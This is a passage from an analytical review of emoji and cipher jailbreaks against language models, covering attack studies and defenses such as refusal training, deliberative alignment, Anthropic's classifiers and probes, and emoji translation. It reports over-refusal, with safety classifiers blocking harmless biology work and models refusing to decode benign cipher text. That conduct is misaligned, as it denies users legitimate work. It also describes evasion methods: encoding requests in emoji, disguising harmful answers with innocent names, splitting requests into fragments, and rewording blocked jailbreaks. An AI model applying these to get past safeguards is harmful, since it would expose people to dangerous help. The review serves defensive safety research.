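They conclude that the models differed significantly, citing a chi-square statistic of 32.94. This statistic compares the observed counts with those expected if all the models behaved alike. The 200 responses included 13 successes, 73 partial responses and 114 failures, so the expected counts for each of the four models are 3.25, 18.25 and 28.5. Squaring each difference between observed and expected counts, dividing by the expected count and adding up the results gives about 9.4. With 6 degrees of freedom, chance alone produces a value at least that large about 15% of the time. The printed counts therefore do not show that any of these models is safer than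 another. Even Qwen's lack of successes is weak evidence that it is safer, because a model that answered 5% of such prompts would still answer none of 50 about 8% of the time.

The compliance figures don't match the paper's definition either. Gopinadh and Hussain count failed and partial responses as compliant, so compliance should be 100% minus the success rate, or 90% for Gemma and Mistral and 94% for Llama. Only Qwen's reported figure matches. Gemma and Mistral have identical outcomes in the table, but their compliance figures are 22 points apart.

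Gopinadh's August 2026 paper, *Are LLMs Safe Beyond Text*, reports the same models, success rates and chi-square statistic. The two papers evidently describe the same experiment, so they should count as one study.

The experiment had no plain-text control, so it cannot show whether emoji made the models more or less likely to help. Maddula (2026), who gives the same e-mail address as Gopinadh and is presumably the same person, reports a follow-up in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*. In that study, Mistral 7B gave harmful help with 91% of 300 plain requests. The requests and the grading differ, but the emoji in the earlier experiment may well have made Mistral less likely to help, by hiding what the prompts were asking for.

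Maddula tested decorative emoji by putting them around requests whose wording stayed the same. Across the five models, the rate of harmful help fell slightly, from 22.87% to 20.27%. It rose from 91.00% to 98.67% for Mistral 7B and fell from 12.00% to 0.33% for Gemma 2 9B. However, the emoji version also put each request inside a short question. A version with a similar question and invisible characters instead of emoji lowered Gemma's rate almost as far, to 0.67%, so the question may explain the drop better than the emoji do. Mistral's rate with that version was 82.33%, so the emoji may have contributed to its rise.

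Differences in the prompts seem the most likely reason that Cui and colleagues found ratios of 28% to 66% and Gopinadh and Hussain only 0% to 10%. Cui and colleagues started from complete requests and had people check that the meaning survived. Gopinadh and Hussain's examples are short questions in which emoji carry nearly all the content, and the many partial responses suggest that the models often didn't understand the questions. The direct-answer instruction may have widened the gap, since it discouraged Cui and colleagues' models from discussing the emoji instead of replying. The choice of models can't fully explain the gap, because Llama 3 8B appears in both studies, at 28.46% and 6%. A stricter standard in Gopinadh and Hussain's study can't explain it either, because Cui and colleagues counted only the worst possible score. The keyword lists were also unreliable. "Harm" and "attack"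 counted toward success and "cannot" toward failure, although an ordinary refusal can easily contain all three, so the results depended heavily on the check by hand.

### Models released in 2026

All the models in Cui and colleagues' study date from 2023 or 2024. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 47 published jailbreaks on newer models, using 50 AdvBench requests. One of the jailbreaks was a simple emoji attack based on Gopinadh and Hussain's. This attack never succeeded against Qwen3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model from 2025, and it succeeded once against DeepSeek-V4 Flash.

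These rates are far below what Cui and colleagues found, but the prompts resemble the ones that did poorly on small models in Gopinadh and Hussain's experiment. The low rates may reflect better refusal training, a weak attack or both. Running Cui and colleagues' 520 prompts on the newer models would help distinguish these explanations. Ma and colleagues found that more elaborate attacks using emoji succeeded far more often on the same models.

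## What developers have done and how well it works

OpenAI does not appear to have announced a fix aimed at emoji. SecurityWeek only inferred that the company had patched Figueroa's jailbreaks in 2024. OpenAI has confirmed fixing at least one other ChatGPT jailbreak, which involved historical time periods. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of security flaws, published a spokesperson's statement about it.

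The defenses that OpenAI and Anthropic have described are general: training the model to refuse more kinds of requests, training it to reason about its rules before it answers, and adding separate safety classifiers. Any of these could stop an emoji-encoded request if some part of the system works out what the request means or recognizes the answer as harmful.

### Training on more kinds of requests

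The most direct remedy for mismatched generalization is to extend refusal training to the forms it missed. A developer takes harmful requests that the model already refuses, rewrites them in emoji, Base64 or another form, and trains the model to refuse those versions too. The training also needs harmless requests in the same forms, paired with useful answers. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse anything that looks encoded.

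The developer may not need examples of every encoding, since Yang and colleagues' safety training weakened emoji prompts without including any.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with new techniques of this general kind and describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of OpenAI's jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, which means the share of requests not refused fell by about four-fifths.

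That is a large improvement, but it's hard to say how much of it applies to emoji. The figure covers a whole set of cyber jailbreaks, so a model could reach 91.5% and still do badly on one form of encoding. Refusals also need to be weighed against wrongful refusals of harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would score 100%.

### Reasoning about the rules before answering

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the text of its safety rules. Earlier methods used written rules to decide which answers to reward but trained the model only on the results, so it had to learn the rules indirectly.

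The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers.
2. It gives a model a set of prompts together with the relevant safety rules, and collects chains of thought that refer to those rules. A second model, which can see the rules, filters out poor examples.
3. It removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on what remains, so that the model learns to recall the rules by itself.
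4. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to improve the model's reasoning. The model that scores the answers can see the rules.

OpenAI's main example is a request written in ROT13 to o1, one of the first models trained this way. The user asked how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website and told the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the text letter by letter, noted that the user seemed to be trying to trick it, and compared the request with OpenAI's policy. It then refused.

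The same approach could plausibly work on emoji. GPT-4o usually recognized the harmful intent of emoji-encoded requests when Cui and colleagues asked about it, and a reasoning model can check for such intent before it answers. But it may misinterpret the emoji in a harmful request as harmless.

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test, and XSTest, a set of harmless requests that a cautious model might wrongly refuse. The announcement's chart shows o1 balancing resistance to jailbreaks with answering harmless requests better than the other models. The announcement gives no separate result for emoji and no figure for the cost of the extra reasoning text generated with every answer.

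The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teaching the rules, because o1 was also better at reasoning than GPT-4o. An outside attempt to reproduce the method suggests that reasoning ability matters a great deal. *STAIR* (2025) trained small open reasoning models on 25,000 safety prompts combined with written policies. The models refused more of the plain harmful questions but remained vulnerable to jailbreaks. The paper suggests that the models may have reasoned too poorly, the data may have been too simple, or the lack of reinforcement learning may have been to blame. The researchers were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason than OpenAI to get the best results from this one.

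### Checking the question and the answer

A safety classifier can block a harmful exchange even when the chatbot fails to refuse. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, used one classifier to check the user's message and another to check the answer as the chatbot wrote it. Language models generated the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of what the classifiers should and should not block.

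Anthropic tested the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 synthetic attack prompts. According to NeuronFeed, a news site, they cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's paper on their successor.

Checking answers should be especially useful against requests written in emoji, because the reply is usually in ordinary language. A classifier can recognize a dangerous answer even if it could not read the question. Attackers made this harder by also disguising the answer, for example by having the model use innocent names for dangerous chemicals. They also split requests into fragments and hid them in longer harmless texts.

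Such disguises can make the answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one of these attacks and to 32.3% under another. The difference suggests that an attacker might find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

The new system therefore checks each part of an answer together with the question that led to it, which the researchers call exchange classification. They then reduced the cost by sending only suspicious exchanges to the more expensive classifier. In the final version, a probe does the first check. A probe is a simple formula that turns the chatbot's internal activations into a score, and it costs almost nothing because the chatbot has already computed those activations. About 5.5% of exchanges go on to the second classifier, and the system combines the two results:

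final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic tested each version by paying people to look for a single jailbreak that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards.

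| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost compared with older design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Nobody found an attack that got the final version to answer all eight questions, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of trying. But there were too few vulnerabilities to rank the systems reliably. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate. That is better evidence that checking questions and answers together helps,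 although the systems protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments during the series. Experts outside the paid program used automated tools and considerable effort to find jailbreaks of the two-stage version that worked on all the questions.

The saving in computing is much clearer. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1%. Most of the drop in refusals did not come from the new design. The paper compares the final version's refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but its own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests.

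Cunningham and colleagues discuss ciphers, Base64 and word substitutions, but the main text of their paper doesn't mention emoji. Wei and colleagues argued that a safety mechanism must be as capable as the model it protects. The probe may have an advantage here because it uses that model's own activations, which may already reflect what the emoji mean. But a probe trained mostly on plain requests might miss the emoji versions, which produced visibly different activations in Cui and colleagues' study. Testing the probe on matched pairs of plain and emoji requests would show whether it does.

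Wei, Liu and Erichson (2025) found in *Emoji Attack* that emoji can also mislead language models that judge whether text is harmful.

### Safeguards on the models of 2026

Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a defense. Shortly after the model's launch in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A few weeks later, the company added a classifier against a different reported technique that had prompted US export controls. The classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Success against one known technique is weak evidence about new ones, and Pliny said in 2024 that changing a few words was often enough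 to make a blocked jailbreak work again.

These safeguards also blocked a lot of harmless work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such mistakes, while still blocking risky subjects such as virology. An average refusal rate over all traffic can hide this problem. If a classifier refuses one request in 2,000 but most of those come from biologists, it may be a serious nuisance to them while other users hardly notice.

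Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the company's tests before release, states that Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity". Anthropic expects the cybersecurity classifiers to keep blocking some harmless uses, though fewer than at Fable 5's launch. Mythos 5.1, the same model without these extra safeguards, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Newer models therefore do not always refuse better on their own, and they may depend more on the classifiers.

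The card's summary gives no separate result for emoji. Even without a critical jailbreak, an emoji prompt could still sometimes get a less dangerous answer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current Fable model as having strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. An emoji-encoded question about running a scam would probably fall outside both subjects, leaving the model's refusal training as the main defense.

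In *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, Townsend (2026) reported in August that encoding attacks using encrypted prompts still got past safeguards in both chatbots.

### Turning emoji into words before the check

A developer could also translate the emoji in each message into words and run the safety check on the translation. This would help a classifier that is more accurate on words than on emoji, and would let a keyword filter find terms the emoji had hidden.

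The simplest method is to replace each emoji with its official Unicode name. This takes little compute and is predictable, but people often use emoji to mean something else. "Who is the 🐐 of tennis?" would become "Who is the goat of tennis?", which works because English speakers use the word in the same way. But Cui and colleagues' banknote with wings would become "money with wings", and a filter looking for "scam" would miss it. A language model could instead translate each emoji based on its context, but this would take more compute, and the translation might still differ from the meaning the chatbot acts on.

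Replacing the emoji request with even a good translation would probably stop only some of the jailbreaks. In Cui and colleagues' tests, turning the emoji back into words removed about half of the extremely harmful answers on average, and far fewer for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Replacing the user's message with a translation would also damage harmless requests, such as a question about which emoji to put on an invitation. It seems better to leave the message unchanged and check both the original and the translation, blocking the request if either looks harmful. This protects against a translation that hides the harm, but it gives the classifier two chances to wrongly flag a harmless message.

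### Refusing harmless requests about encoded text

A defense that treats encoded text as suspicious may stop jailbreaks but also refuse legitimate work. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) measured this in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* by asking five models to decode text in nine ciphers. The texts included 78 harmless passages and 100 harmful instructions, and the models only had to decode them. They count a refusal to decode as an error, because decoding a harmful question doesn't answer it, and a parent or content moderator may have a good reason to want to know what a message says.

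Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decoded 99% of the harmless passages written in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed distance along the alphabet, but only 64% of the harmful instructions. GPT-4o's rate fell less, from 90% to 76%, and in Morse code it did equally well on both kinds of text. In Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet, Claude's exact matches fell from 90% to 58%, but most of the wording usually survived, so many of those failures were probably small errors or softened words rather than refusals.

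Maskey and colleagues then tested several defenses on GPT-4o, including a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filter cut the rate of exact answers for harmless passages in Caesar cipher from 90% to 10%, but let both harmful and harmless Morse code through. It was detecting unusual text rather than harm. It would probably be a poor defense against emoji, which are common in ordinary messages.

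Maskey and colleagues also tested Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier. It made almost no difference when it checked only the encoded input. When it checked the output, GPT-4o's average rate of exactly decoding harmful instructions fell from 42% to 5%, and its rate for harmless passages stayed about the same. They conclude that an input check works only if it can interpret the encoded message.

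These results support checking outputs, but the task made that check unusually easy because a correct output repeated the harmful text in plain words. The output check also blocked the decoding that the researchers wanted to allow. They suggest that an input check should warn the chatbot about a suspicious message rather than reject it, so that the chatbot can explain the message without carrying out the request. Their ciphers did not include emoji, but a model should likewise be able to tell a worried parent what a string of emoji means and still refuse to act on it.
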